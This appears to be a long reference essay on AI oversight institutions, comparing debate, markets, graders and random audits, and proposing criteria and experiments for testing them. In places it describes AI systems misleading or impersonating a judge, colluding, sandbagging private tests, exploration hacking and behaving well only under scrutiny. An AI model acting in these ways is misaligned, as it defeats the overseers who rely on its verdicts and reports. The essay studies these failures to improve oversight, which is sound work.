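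Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing any offers, a buyer expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other buying rule that uses only purchased information. The theorem assumes that the buyer reasons perfectly about probabilities. It also takes the sellers' offers as given, so it doesn't show that sellers would offer the right context or look for better evidence. It doesn't guarantee the best decision given everything on sale either, because information costs money and the buyer will sometimes sensibly choose not to buy it. They have built a server that runs the protocol but report no trial of it.

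### Paying for contributions afterwards

A seller whose evidence takes a lot of computing time to produce needs assurance that it will be paid. For training, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore propose a different mechanism, which extends market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of one model take turns adding information until none has an expected gain from adding more. Once all the information is in, the judge rewards each contribution for how much it improved the decision, minus its cost.

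In the example with the suspicious lemma, a copy that made the claim without its context would lose 0.05 if a second copy added the context, and the second copy would gain 0.09. So the first copy does better by revealing both facts at once, which earns it 0.04. In equilibrium, the first copy gives the most valuable information that no later copy can profitably correct, and the others add nothing.

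The market has to stay open to new contributors, because a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward. The group can't do this if another copy could always enter and expose the collusion. Open entry protects the judge from such collusion and lets in new methods.

The mechanism can still suppress the truth when defending it uses more points than it earns. Suppose the judge is inclined to reject a correct proof, and the right verdict is worth 1 point more than the wrong one. A remark explaining why the proof works uses few points, as does an objection that seems to refute the remark, but answering the objection takes a long derivation that uses 100 points. No copy will give up 100 points to gain 1, so the objection would stand. The first copy predicts this and doesn't make the remark, so the judge rejects the proof.

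Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge can never lose more than it would cost to defend the right answer. In this example, that limit would be 100 points, although only 1 is at stake. Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments are a serious problem because they too can make the right answer cost far more to defend than is at stake.

Paying for improvements also works badly when two sellers each hold half of the evidence. Suppose one knows that a lemma fails for even numbers and the other knows that the proof applies it to an even number. Neither fact alone changes the verdict, so the second seller to speak earns the whole reward and the first gets nothing. Copies of one model can avoid this by stating both facts together, but independent sellers with different methods would each want to wait for the other to speak.

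### Providers with different biases

Buyers might also benefit from competition between sellers they have no reason to trust. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who can choose among several AI providers, none of which shares her aims. Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to hers (her utility function lies near the convex hull of theirs).

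Suppose a doctor wants whatever is best for the patient, and two drug companies each offer her an AI adviser. Each company also values the patient's benefit, but adds 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its own drug and subtracts 0.2 if she prescribes its rival's. Neither adviser is well aligned with the doctor, but the biases cancel, so the average of the two companies' aims is exactly hers.

In the simplest version of the game, each provider commits to a way of answering, and the user tries them all and picks the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. Here ε is the largest gap, over all her possible actions and circumstances, between her utility and the weighted average, after adding the constant that makes this gap smallest.

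The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user were losing more than 2ε compared with what a perfectly aligned model would give her. Any provider could then win her over by answering as that model would. In equilibrium no provider wants to, so each provider's utility is at least as high in the present outcome as in the aligned one, and so is the weighted average of their utilities. But that average differs from the user's own utility by at most ε in each outcome, so she can lose at most 2ε.

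Advisers with opposite biases aren't enough if each ignores the other. In another of their examples, a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each choose what to reveal as if nobody else would speak. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer always identifies an innocent client, but passes off half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge is right two-thirds of the time, as often as by convicting everybody. If the two lawyers respond to each other, the theorem guarantees the right verdict every time.

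The assumption about averages fails when all providers share a bias. If every model's aims include an extra 0.3 for some outcomes, perhaps those in which the user accepts a fluent but wrong proof, then so does every weighted average of them. The best constant is then 0.15, ε is also 0.15, and the theorem guarantees only that the user loses no more than 0.3. Models trained by similar methods on ratings from similar people may well share biases.

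To test the assumption, Collina and colleagues wrote 100 variations of one prompt, as if 100 developers had each tried to capture the same values. They then combined the resulting AI ratings to reproduce a target set of ratings. The best weighted average had a squared error 52% lower than the best single version on ethical scenarios and 71% lower on films. Combinations of nine language models also usually came closer to real people's answers to opinion polls than any one model did. However, these are average errors, while the theorem depends on the largest error. The researchers also needed the target ratings to find the right weights.

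They then computed equilibria for small games with up to six AI providers, a few possible situations and one message each. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicted, and usually better. In most cases, adding just a second provider helped her considerably.

The providers in this model care about what the user does even if she picks another provider, so the result doesn't apply directly to sellers who want to maximise their sales. The user also has to know how well each provider would serve her on average. For proofs, that would mean testing the providers on cases with known answers. All the providers have the same information. Competition can stop them from misusing it, but none of them can gain by finding a better way to check a lemma.

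## Comparing imperfect institutions with one another

Every arrangement for overseeing AI has a known fault. A model can learn to fool a single grader, critics in a debate learn to quibble, and buyers in a market may not recognise a careful audit. A designer therefore has to choose among flawed options. Economists make such choices using comparative institutional analysis, which compares workable but imperfect institutions with one another instead of with an ideal.

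### Why it isn't enough to find a fault

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, which he gives up by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. As long as bargaining costs nothing, the herd is the same size whether or not the law makes him pay for damage.

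But bargaining takes resources, because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Suppose the third steer is worth $2 to the cattle-raiser and striking a deal costs $2. If he has to pay for the $3 of crops the steer destroys, he gives it up. If he doesn't, the steer stays, because removing it would bring a net gain of only $1, which is less than the cost of the deal. The choice of rule therefore affects whether the steer is kept.

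Oversight protocols differ for a similar reason. A judge who could check all 400 pages of the proof without any time or effort would reach the same verdict under any of them. The designer therefore has to compare how much time and effort it takes to check, argue and enforce under each protocol. Coase compared markets, firms, government regulation and doing nothing, and concluded that "all solutions have costs" and that only a detailed study of how each works in practice could show which to use. Doing nothing is also an option for the designer, who can decline to rely on the proof if the best available protocol is still too unreliable.

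Harold Demsetz attacked the opposite habit in a 1969 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes at length. Economists with this habit see that a real arrangement falls short of an ideal one and conclude that the real one is inefficient. Demsetz accepted using an ideal as a yardstick, provided economists measure every practical alternative against it. According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, he was criticizing Arrow's work on invention, which had shown that a free market might produce too little innovation, but not that any actual government would do better.

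Demsetz thought this habit led to three fallacies: that the grass is greener elsewhere, that there is a free lunch, and that "people could be different". Someone commits the grass-is-greener fallacy if they show that debaters can mislead a judge and then recommend an auditor that nobody has tested against the same tricks. The third is less clearly a fallacy in oversight, because a designer can retrain the participants, although the rewards for retraining come from the same imperfect judge.

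Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, turned the comparison of imperfect institutions into a test. He presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a better feasible one and put it in place with an expected net gain. The calculation includes the cost of switching but leaves out any cost that is the same under every alternative.

Suppose a company's grader misjudges 12 proofs in every 100 and debate would misjudge 9. Count each error as a loss of 10 points, and the extra computing for debate as a loss of 12 points per 100 proofs. Debate is then better by 18 points per 100 proofs. If training and testing the debaters counts as a loss of 900 points, the company makes that up after 5,000 proofs. A company with only 2,000 proofs left to judge should keep its grader, even though debate would be better if the debaters were already trained and tested.

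Williamson lets critics overturn the presumption by showing that the obstacles to change are unfair. One such obstacle might be a vendor keeping its grader secret so that nobody can test a rival against it. Even so, the presumption seems too generous to existing oversight arrangements, because few of them have faced a serious competitor.

A designer may not be able to avoid the choice by running a market and stepping in only when it goes wrong, because the power to step in can weaken the market's incentives. Williamson makes this argument about companies. If a large firm could buy a supplier, leave it to run itself and intervene only when that helped, larger firms would always do better and a single firm would end up making everything. In practice, nobody can hold the owner to a promise to intervene only when it helps. The owner controls the accounts and can shift the supplier's profits to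 itself, so the supplier's managers have less reason to make any. A designer who can revise rewards at will creates a similar problem, even without bad intentions. If the designer often cancels rewards for methods that look strange, training will stop reinforcing strange methods, including the ones that work.

### What rewards leave out

Contracts between people are nearly always incomplete. Nobody can foresee every situation, writing out even the foreseeable ones takes effort, and courts can't verify everything that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that rewards for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that designers should expect this instead of treating it as an accident.

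In an example from earlier work on AI safety, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When a vase of water is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward has no term for vases. A person paid for each box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it either. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would feel guilty. Courts and customs supply the terms missing from her contract, and both sides know this when they make the agreement.

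The solver that impersonated the judge in the training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues was in the robot's position. Its reward depended on the judge's votes and included no penalty for forgery. A barrister who earned money only by winning would still hesitate to forge a judge's notes, because she could lose her licence. The designer of an oversight protocol has to build in an equivalent deterrent, such as an appeal to a slower judge or a power to cancel rewards.

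Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think outside penalties will be hard to apply to AI systems. They suggest building systems that predict which actions a community would condemn and count those actions as losses. This would cover many cases the designer never listed. But a system that learns from what people have condemned may learn to avoid only the offences people notice.

Incomplete rewards also affect how strongly a designer should reward what a judge can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who explained that a school might pay teachers a fixed salary because pay based on test scores would draw effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a large reward for each error an auditor finds could draw effort away from explaining the errors clearly.

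They also discuss Aghion and Tirole's result that an agent has less reason to gather information if its superior knows enough to overrule it, so a superior can sometimes gain by staying uninformed. Suppose an auditor gives up 3 points to search for evidence and earns 5 if the resulting conclusion decides the verdict. If the judge substitutes its own conclusion half the time, the search earns 2.5 points on average, less than the 3 given up, so the auditor does better not to search. A more knowledgeable judge could therefore end up with less evidence, unless the designer rewards the search whether or not the judge uses the result.

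### Rules for changing the rules

Since every set of rewards will have gaps, it matters who can fix the gaps. Ostrom (2005), a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources, distinguishes three levels of rules. Operational rules govern what people do from day to day, collective-choice rules determine who can change the operational rules and how, and constitutional rules determine who makes the collective-choice rules.

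Kenton, Janzer and colleagues set the 150-word limit, an operational rule, after critics had won almost every debate. In a deployed protocol, someone would need to notice the problem and have the authority to set such a limit. A win rate near 100% is easy to notice, but it is harder to notice a slow drift towards arguments that exploit one of the judge's blind spots.

Agarwal and colleagues automated part of this work with a controller that switched between reward tables. Automating repairs creates a new target for manipulation. If such a controller relied on the judge's verdicts instead of program tests, misleading the judge would earn rewards in the current round and could also make the rules more favourable in the next.

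### How people discover things they can't yet verify

Hubinger, who proposed market making, has compared scalable oversight with the history of science. Scientists have repeatedly converged on truths nobody knew beforehand, so he asks what led them there and how a developer might train AI systems in a similar way.

| In human science | Nearest equivalent in AI training | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|---|
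| Testing ideas against outcomes | Rewards for results that a test can check | Essential, but doesn't reward sharing |
| Peer review | Rewards from a grader or from a debate's judge | Sceptical |
| Working on a problem in good faith and sharing the results | Letting a model reason at length, then training it on what it found | Promising, but hard to turn into a training procedure |
| Markets | Training models to forecast, and rewarding ideas that change the forecasts | Works well for people, little explored for AI |

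He argues that outcomes reward people for making progress but not for sharing it. AI companies, for example, discover many things that they don't publish. Likewise, a participant that finds a faster way to check lemmas will win more disputes whether or not it explains the method.

Hubinger groups debate with peer review because both reward people or models for satisfying a judge. His doubts come from the replication crisis, in which researchers across whole fields learned to produce publishable results that later studies could not reproduce. He thinks most good science comes from people who care about the problem. Markets appeal to him because they depend on outcomes but pay earlier. For example, an inventor who convinces investors can raise money before anyone knows whether the idea works.

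One commenter replied that scientific institutions rely on selecting honest people and do little to make people honest. They had seen colleagues become less honest over time, and had been told to cut a line admitting that a team chose one chemical over another because it was cheaper. Another commenter, with 23 years in research, agreed that the people tend to be good but the process corrupts them.

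These are personal impressions, but they suggest a problem with copying the institutions of science. Good-faith work requires honest participants, which oversight is supposed to produce. A developer could instead train many versions of a model and keep the most honest, selecting far more strictly than any university can. But selecting on observed behaviour also favours models that misbehave only when nobody is watching, as Bergemann and colleagues warn.

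A researcher who designs markets for AI mathematicians raised a different problem in the same discussion. If the reward depends only on what participants tell one another and the judge, they can settle on a consistent but false account. Suppose two participants label claims "true" or "false", and each earns 1 point whenever their labels match. Honest labelling is an equilibrium, but so is swapping the two labels. If only one participant switched back to honest labels, its labels would never match the other's and it would earn nothing.

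The researcher expects that having experiments settle a small share of claims would remove the false equilibria, but has not tested this. In the labelling example, a small share can be enough, but only if the tested claims count for far more than the others. Suppose experiments settle 2% of the claims, nobody knows in advance which, and a correct label on one of those earns *R* points instead of the usual reward for matching. A participant in the false equilibrium averages 0.98 points per claim. If it alone switched to honest labels, it would average 0.02*R*, which is higher only if *R* is above 49.

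We may never be able to test the answers to some questions. Another commenter pointed out that neither outcomes nor markets seem to help with philosophy, which leaves people to rely on good-faith work by a system they already have reason to trust.

### Adversaries and investigators in court

Legal systems offer a more direct comparison. Debate resembles the adversarial procedure of English and American courts, in which the parties gather the evidence and the judge decides between them. Giving the judge its own auditor resembles the inquisitorial procedure common in continental Europe, in which the judge takes an active part in the investigation.

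Theorists disagree about whether adversarial or inquisitorial procedures work better. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither dominates. In their model, an adversarial judge compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial judge averages all the evidence.

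A simple calculation shows why the answer can go either way. If ten pieces of evidence are spread evenly between two limits around the truth, the midpoint between the highest and lowest has a typical error about a third smaller than that of the average of all ten. If the evidence follows a bell curve instead, the midpoint's typical error is about a third larger, because one outlier can move it a long way.

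Experiments by Block, Parker and colleagues suggest that which procedure works better depends largely on what each party knows. When only the party that deserved to lose knew a damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and produced more accurate verdicts. When the party that deserved to win had a clue to the fact, the adversarial procedure did better. When the fact never came to light, inquisitorial judges were more accurate, contrary to Shin's prediction. These results fit the obfuscated arguments problem in debate, where an honest critic struggles if it has no idea which step is wrong.

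*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) studied competing experts using maths problems with known answers. Subjects had 60 seconds to answer each problem, gaining 50 cents for a right answer and losing 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, the experimenters showed the answer to two other subjects, the experts, who then each told the group "a" or "b". One expert earned money if the group answered correctly and the other had the opposite interest, but the group didn't know which was which.

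Subjects who heard the experts did better than subjects who worked alone, even though in theory the group should have ignored both experts. This was mainly because both experts often told the truth and subjects trusted them when they agreed. Adding a threat of verification and a small penalty for lying made the experts much more truthful, and within the range tested, small penalties could work as well as large ones. Letting the experts exchange reasons also improved the group's answers but did not make the experts more honest.

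The last result is encouraging for debate, and the verification result is encouraging for random audits. But *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) reports that competing testimony alone did not bring unsophisticated subjects up to the level of sophisticated ones. Hearing both sides may therefore not be enough for a weak judge to perform as well as a strong one.

Competition also failed to help in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024). In the experiment, an adviser knew a number between −100 and 100 and reported it to someone who had to guess whether it was positive or negative. The adviser wanted a particular guess and could exaggerate, at a cost that grew with the size of the lie. Adding a second adviser with the opposite interest did not improve the guesses, and total spending on lies roughly doubled. The advisers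 could send only a number and could not answer each other, so they competed in a more limited way than debaters do. Albertazzi and colleagues also found mixed results in earlier experiments, where some decision-makers learned more from two advisers than from one and others didn't.

Opposing sides can waste a lot trying to win a dispute. In a litigation game over a prize of 100 points, 234 students in Switzerland spent an average of 53 points per side when the parties' own efforts mostly decided the case, so the two sides together spent more than the prize was worth. When the judge's evidence counted for more, they spent an average of 41 per side. The deserving side also won more often in that version, but the game assumed that the judge's evidence always favoured that side, whereas a real judge of a 400-page proof could investigate and still be wrong.

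Small changes in procedure can matter as much as the choice between the two systems. In a model by Fluet and Lanzi (2021), allowing cross-examination makes decisions worse, because it too often makes the truth look false and gives both parties less reason to gather information. Letting a party's own advocate question the party again gives the judge more information. This supports giving the author of the proof a right to reply, which helped the weaker judge in the training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues.

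### Participants that a designer can copy, retrain and reset

Some of these legal findings may not apply to AI systems. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) concludes that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that it can produce large inequalities because the parties' wealth limits what they can spend on investigating. The designer of an AI debate can give both sides the same computing budget and cap it to prevent waste.

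A designer can also restart an AI judge without the misleading material it has seen. In a 1972 experiment, Thibaut and colleagues found that adversarial presentation reduced the effect of a decision-maker's earlier bias on the verdict. This is an important advantage with people, who can't choose to forget a misleading newspaper story. It matters less when comparing protocols for AI judges, because they can be restarted, though restarting wouldn't remove biases from the judge's training.

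A witness in court who is asked the same question repeatedly will remember the earlier answers, but a model can be copied, so a designer can ask a hundred fresh copies why a lemma holds and look for contradictions. This should expose a model that makes up a different explanation each time, but copies that have learned the same false explanation will all repeat it without communicating.

Retraining is the most serious difference. In experiments, people often reveal more than self-interest predicts, and Albertazzi and colleagues note that a prominent explanation is that people dislike lying. That may be why competing experts so often told the truth in the maths experiment and why small penalties worked. A model that trains for thousands of rounds under the same rules may lose any reluctance to lie if lying earns more reward. The legal experiments therefore show only how a procedure works with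 fairly honest beginners. This is also the main limitation of tests with untrained AI participants.

### Four ways to judge the proof

The table compares four arrangements for judging the 400-page proof. The times assume a human expert needs 400 hours to check all of it and 1 hour to check one disputed step. The auditors check one proof in every 100, chosen at random, in full.

| | Single AI grader | Debate | Market | Random audits |
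|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per proof | None | 1 hour | Time to compare offers | 4 hours on average |
| Who can enter | The designer's grader | The designer's debaters | Any seller, given some starting money | Auditors the designer appoints |
| Collusion | Possible if author and grader are similar models | Hard, since one side's gain is the other's loss | Possible if no newcomer can enter | Possible if auditors gain nothing by reporting errors |
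| Manipulating the judge | No rival to expose it | An opponent can expose it, or try it too | Other sellers can profit by exposing it | Works only if it survives a full check |
| Disclosing new methods | No reward | Judge sees the error found, not how the critic found it | Sellers may profit from secrecy | Auditor reports errors, not methods |
| Repairing the rules | Designer, with little warning | Designer, who may notice odd win rates | Buyers can change sellers, but only the designer can change how sellers earn | Designer, with an estimate of the error rate |

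None of the four directly rewards a participant for disclosing a better method. This is a smaller problem within one company than in science, because the developer can copy a successful model without understanding how it works. But a copied method that nobody understands is hard to correct, and a buyer in a market can't copy an independent seller's model. A designer who wants participants to disclose their methods will have to reward disclosure separately, for example by rewarding a participant when others use its method successfully.

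Open entry makes the market attractive over the long run. The market's other advantages depend on buyers who can recognise good evidence, and the experiments so far give little reason to be confident that AI buyers can.

Random audits are nearly useless for a single important proof, because there is a 99% chance that nobody will check it. Debate at least produces a reason to accept or reject that proof. It works best when the critic can locate an error, which is easier in a program because the critic can often run it and show the judge a failure. If the critic can't locate the error in a proof, the designer should either have the whole proof checked or not accept it.

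Random audits are much more effective when used in training on many proofs. If a bluff gains the author 1 extra point, and a full check catches 80% of bluffs, then auditing one proof in 100 deters bluffing as long as a caught bluff loses more than 125 points. Courts can rarely impose penalties that far above the gain from an offence, but a training designer can easily deduct that many points. The audit rate also stays fixed, whereas the auditor in the earlier solver-and-auditor example responded to harsher penalties by inspecting less.

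Such rare penalties may not affect training the way the arithmetic suggests. In a method that compares responses in groups of eight, about 92% of groups would contain no audited proof, and those groups would reinforce bluffing. Many such methods also rescale the rewards within each group, which would cancel most of the effect of a larger penalty. The designer could audit more often early in training, or concentrate the audits by checking every response in a few groups.

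An AI grader with random human audits is cheap and easy to set up, and the audits let the designer estimate how often the grader is wrong. By Williamson's standard, this is a better alternative to compare with debate than an unaided judge or an unchecked grader. Debate would have to reduce errors enough to justify the cost of training the debaters, when both arrangements use the same amount of human time. The debate experiments described earlier did not include that comparison.

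## Criteria and experiments for testing an oversight institution

To compare debate with an AI grader and random audits, a designer first has to decide what to measure. The seven criteria below are this reference's own synthesis, and none of the experiments described so far covers all of them:

1. the error rate once participants have trained to win
2. the reward for honesty
3. the reward for skill at finding the truth, compared with the reward for skill at misleading the judge
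4. disclosure and reuse of discoveries
5. resistance to collusion
6. cost per correct verdict
7. the ability to detect and repair faulty rules

Participants can learn to game most of these measures, and so can a designer who wants a good score.

### Errors after participants have trained to win

The basic measure is the share of wrong verdicts on questions with known answers, taken at regular intervals while participants train. The trend in this error rate may matter more than its level. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened their judge but let the solver reply to the critic, the judge's verdicts started out worse than the standard judge's but deteriorated at about the same rate. The solver trained with the weaker judge ended up nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge.

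Participants' win rates can't replace a count of errors. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a small example. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. A proposer picks an answer and one of two arguments, and a critic replies. One argument always leads the judge to the right verdict, but after the other the judge believes whatever the critic says. The proposer doesn't know which argument is which, so it keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and drops any that loses.

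A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unreliable argument. If the critic then agrees with it, the proposer wins every round and never corrects its answer. A critic trained to win might well agree, because in the worst case it faces a proposer who can't be beaten, and objecting wins no more rounds than agreeing. If the designer penalises the critic only for losing rounds it could have won, the critic does best to object every time, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. The proposer loses at most 1.5 rounds on average with either critic, so its record of wins would look equally good.

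Lechner and colleagues also prove that a judge's mistakes can multiply. When a model learns from ordinary labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add roughly *k* mistakes in the long run for a good learner. When it learns from debate verdicts, the effect can be much larger. On some problems, the debaters make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but if the judge errs in *k* rounds, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *k* times *d*. This is a worst-case result, and the effect may be smaller in actual training. A tester could measure it by deliberately reversing a few verdicts during training and counting the extra mistakes that follow.

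A designer can make the error rate look low by choosing easy questions, or by stopping before participants discover how to exploit the judge. The tester should therefore fix the length of training in advance. Participants may also hold back. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worry about "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. As one check, they suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back.

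### Rewards for honesty and for finding the truth

The agent score difference already measures the reward for honesty, but a tester should train some participants to deceive the judge instead of only telling them to lie. A designer can raise the average difference by making the judge more confident on easy questions, which is a reason to also report the share of questions on which lying scores higher than honesty.

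The score difference also doesn't show how well informed the judge ends up. In the experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, honesty earned almost the same reward with an unaided judge as under "Propaganda", in which the judge reads one argument for one answer. But the judge's expected score, for which zero is perfect, was −0.24 when unaided and −0.34 under Propaganda. This score weights the judge's accuracy by how often a participant would choose to argue for each answer.

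To test whether extra computing time helps honest or misleading arguments more, the tester can increase one side's budget at a time. Suppose the true answer wins 80% of disputes. Doubling the honest side's budget raises this to 86%, while doubling only the dishonest side's budget lowers it to 77%. Doubling the budget then helps the honest side twice as much. The tester should repeat the measurement every few rounds, because both sides will run out of easy improvements.

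A participant may also find an error and fail to convince the judge of it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested finding errors and convincing the judge separately by training a critic with an answer key. When they rewarded the critic for correctly labelling solutions right or wrong, it learned to label them accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too noisy. So a tester should also ask each participant privately whether a proof is correct. If the critic answers correctly and the judge still gets it wrong, the designer needs a better judge or better rules, and training the critic further may not help much.

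A participant could fail the private test on purpose if looking weak would get it easier opponents or fewer audits. The tester can reduce this incentive by not using the test results to match opponents or choose audits.

### Sharing discoveries without colluding

The simplest measure of disclosure is the number of new methods that participants publish. This number can grow quickly. One project listed on Reservoir, the package registry for the proof-checking language Lean, reports 2,349 verified proofs in less than two weeks from eight human contributors and an uncounted number of AI agents. Contributors didn't have to trust one another, because software checked every proof.

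But a trivial lemma adds as much to such a count as an important one. Counting how often others use a method is better, though two participants can inflate that count by using each other's methods without needing them. The tester can instead remove a published method from the participants that adopted it and measure how much their error rates rise. If removing a method for checking lemmas raises another critic's error rate from 8% to 11%, publishing the method had lowered that critic's error rate by 3 percentage points.

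Participants that share methods can also learn to cooperate against the judge. *SCARCE* (2026) records how AI coding agents treat one another over many rounds. In one set of results, four of the eight models formed coalitions in 10–27% of rounds, and three of those four sometimes excluded other agents. The other four formed none. The agents developed these habits without instructions, over repeated interactions that a single-round test wouldn't include.

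To measure the harm from collusion, a tester needs to know what the participants would have achieved without it. *Colosseum* (2026) starts from an explicit objective for the whole group and calculates what would have happened if some of the agents had acted differently. In oversight, the objective would be a correct verdict. Suppose a critic objects to 30 of 50 bad proofs, and an equally skilled critic with no connection to the proofs' author objects to 42. The difference of 12 suggests that the first critic is protecting the author.

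*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends replaying episodes with communication partly cut off, and choosing some audits at random so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Cutting communication won't expose every kind of collusion, because copies of one model may make the same choices without exchanging messages. It also helps to include a baseline without any governance, as Pierucci and colleagues do in their study of AI firms in a repeated market, to show how much the rules contribute.

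A designer can reduce the conflict between sharing methods and preventing collusion, for example by letting participants publish methods between rounds but barring contact during a dispute.

### Cost per correct verdict

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the cost of a correct answer as the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 30 cents and succeeds 60% of the time, a correct answer costs 50 cents on average. The paper includes a human expert among the options, so an AI system has to be cheaper than hiring someone. In its experiments, having a model vote among several answers, or revise its own, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the expense. Designers should test whether extra debate rounds improve accuracy enough to justify theirs.

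The formula works when somebody can recognise a correct answer and stop, but a judge of the 400-page proof doesn't know which verdicts are correct, and a wrong verdict may do harm. By this formula, a coin toss would be the best protocol, because it uses almost no resources and is right half the time.

One solution is to include the harm. If a verdict costs *C*, a share *e* of verdicts are wrong, and each wrong one does harm worth *H*, then the cost per correct verdict is

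(*C* + *eH*)/(1 − *e*).

Suppose a wrong verdict does $1,000 of harm. Counting that harm, a coin toss costs $1,000 per correct verdict, while a debate that costs $50 to run and is wrong 10% of the time costs about $167 per correct verdict.

A designer can make this figure look better by leaving out the cost of training the participants or by letting the protocol leave hard questions unanswered, so the tester should include that cost and count unanswered questions as failures. Cost comparisons also go out of date quickly. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of solving hard quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

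### Detecting and repairing faulty rules

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes how a team at OpenAI kept finding and fixing faults in debate in late 2019. They used tricky physics questions and wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. When a set of rules failed, they tried to describe the fault precisely, changed the rules, and ran more debates.

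In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The team responded by making each round focus on a single disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity, because they could later reinterpret a 250-character claim to suit themselves. So the team let debaters question earlier copies of their opponents, who couldn't coordinate their answers. Like the earlier fix, this one left a subtler problem, now called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an argument is too large for either debater to understand.

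A tester can measure an institution's ability to find and repair its own faults by planting one, such as a judge that accepts any objection containing a made-up theorem name. The tester then records how many rounds pass before someone notices, how many verdicts are wrong in the meantime, and whether the repair causes errors elsewhere. A separate team should plant the fault, because a designer who knows where it is will find it quickly. Paying participants for each fault they report is risky, since they might create faults to report.

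Some faults are easier to find before training starts. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a staged check of AI judges that rate whether a model's responses are safe. Before training, researchers compare the judge's ratings with human labels to see which way it tends to err. If it errs in only one direction, the model has only one kind of mistake to exploit, and the researchers know what to watch for. During training, a second judge checks the first, and people label 200 responses from the last 50 steps because two similar judges can miss the same errors.

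### A ten-round experiment

An experiment that would apply all seven criteria could compare an AI grader backed by random human audits, an adversarial debate, and a protocol in which two models cooperate to find the answer. Each would get the same number of human hours. The cooperative protocol is included because Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds indefinitely, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake.

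1. One team writes the rules and trains the participants. Another team keeps the test questions and their answers secret. The rules stay fixed, apart from any repairs that the rules themselves allow.
2. In each round, participants train on 10,000 proofs, and only the protocol's verdicts determine their rewards.
3. The testers then pause training, run the protocol on 3,200 hidden proofs, and never use those proofs again.
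4. After the third round, the testers introduce a kind of error that no participant has met. After the sixth, they let in new participants built on a different model. After the eighth, they plant a fault in the judge.
5. They repeat the whole experiment with four times the research budget, meaning the computing time that participants can spend on each proof and on developing new methods.

With 3,200 proofs, the testers have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 8%. Each round needs new proofs, so the whole experiment needs 32,000, though all three protocols can use the same ones. Nobody has that many 400-page proofs with known errors, so the testers would have to take short machine-checked proofs, translate them into ordinary mathematical language, and alter a step in half of them. Software would have to confirm that each altered step is wrong, since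 some changes produce another valid step.

Varying the computing budget shows how participants use extra effort. If errors fall when everyone has more computing time, the rules lead participants to spend at least some of it helping the judge find the truth. If errors stay the same, the participants' extra efforts are cancelling each other out or being wasted. If errors rise, participants are using the extra time to mislead the judge.

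Testers can add new participants to check whether a protocol rewards better methods. They could give one newcomer a method that they know is better, then count the rounds until the newcomer earns more than the established participants. If that never happens, the protocol will probably also fail to reward good methods that participants discover for themselves.

### An example scorecard

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe three imaginary protocols after such an experiment.

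| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts in round 1 | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| Wrong verdicts in round 10 | 15% | 7% | 5% |
| Agent score difference in round 10 (from −2 to 2) | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Change in right verdicts if the honest side's budget doubles | +1 point | +3 points | +2 points |
| Change in right verdicts if the dishonest side's budget doubles | −5 points | −2 points | −1 point |
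| New methods that another participant adopts | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong verdicts in round 10 if participants can exchange messages | 16% | 8% | 19% |
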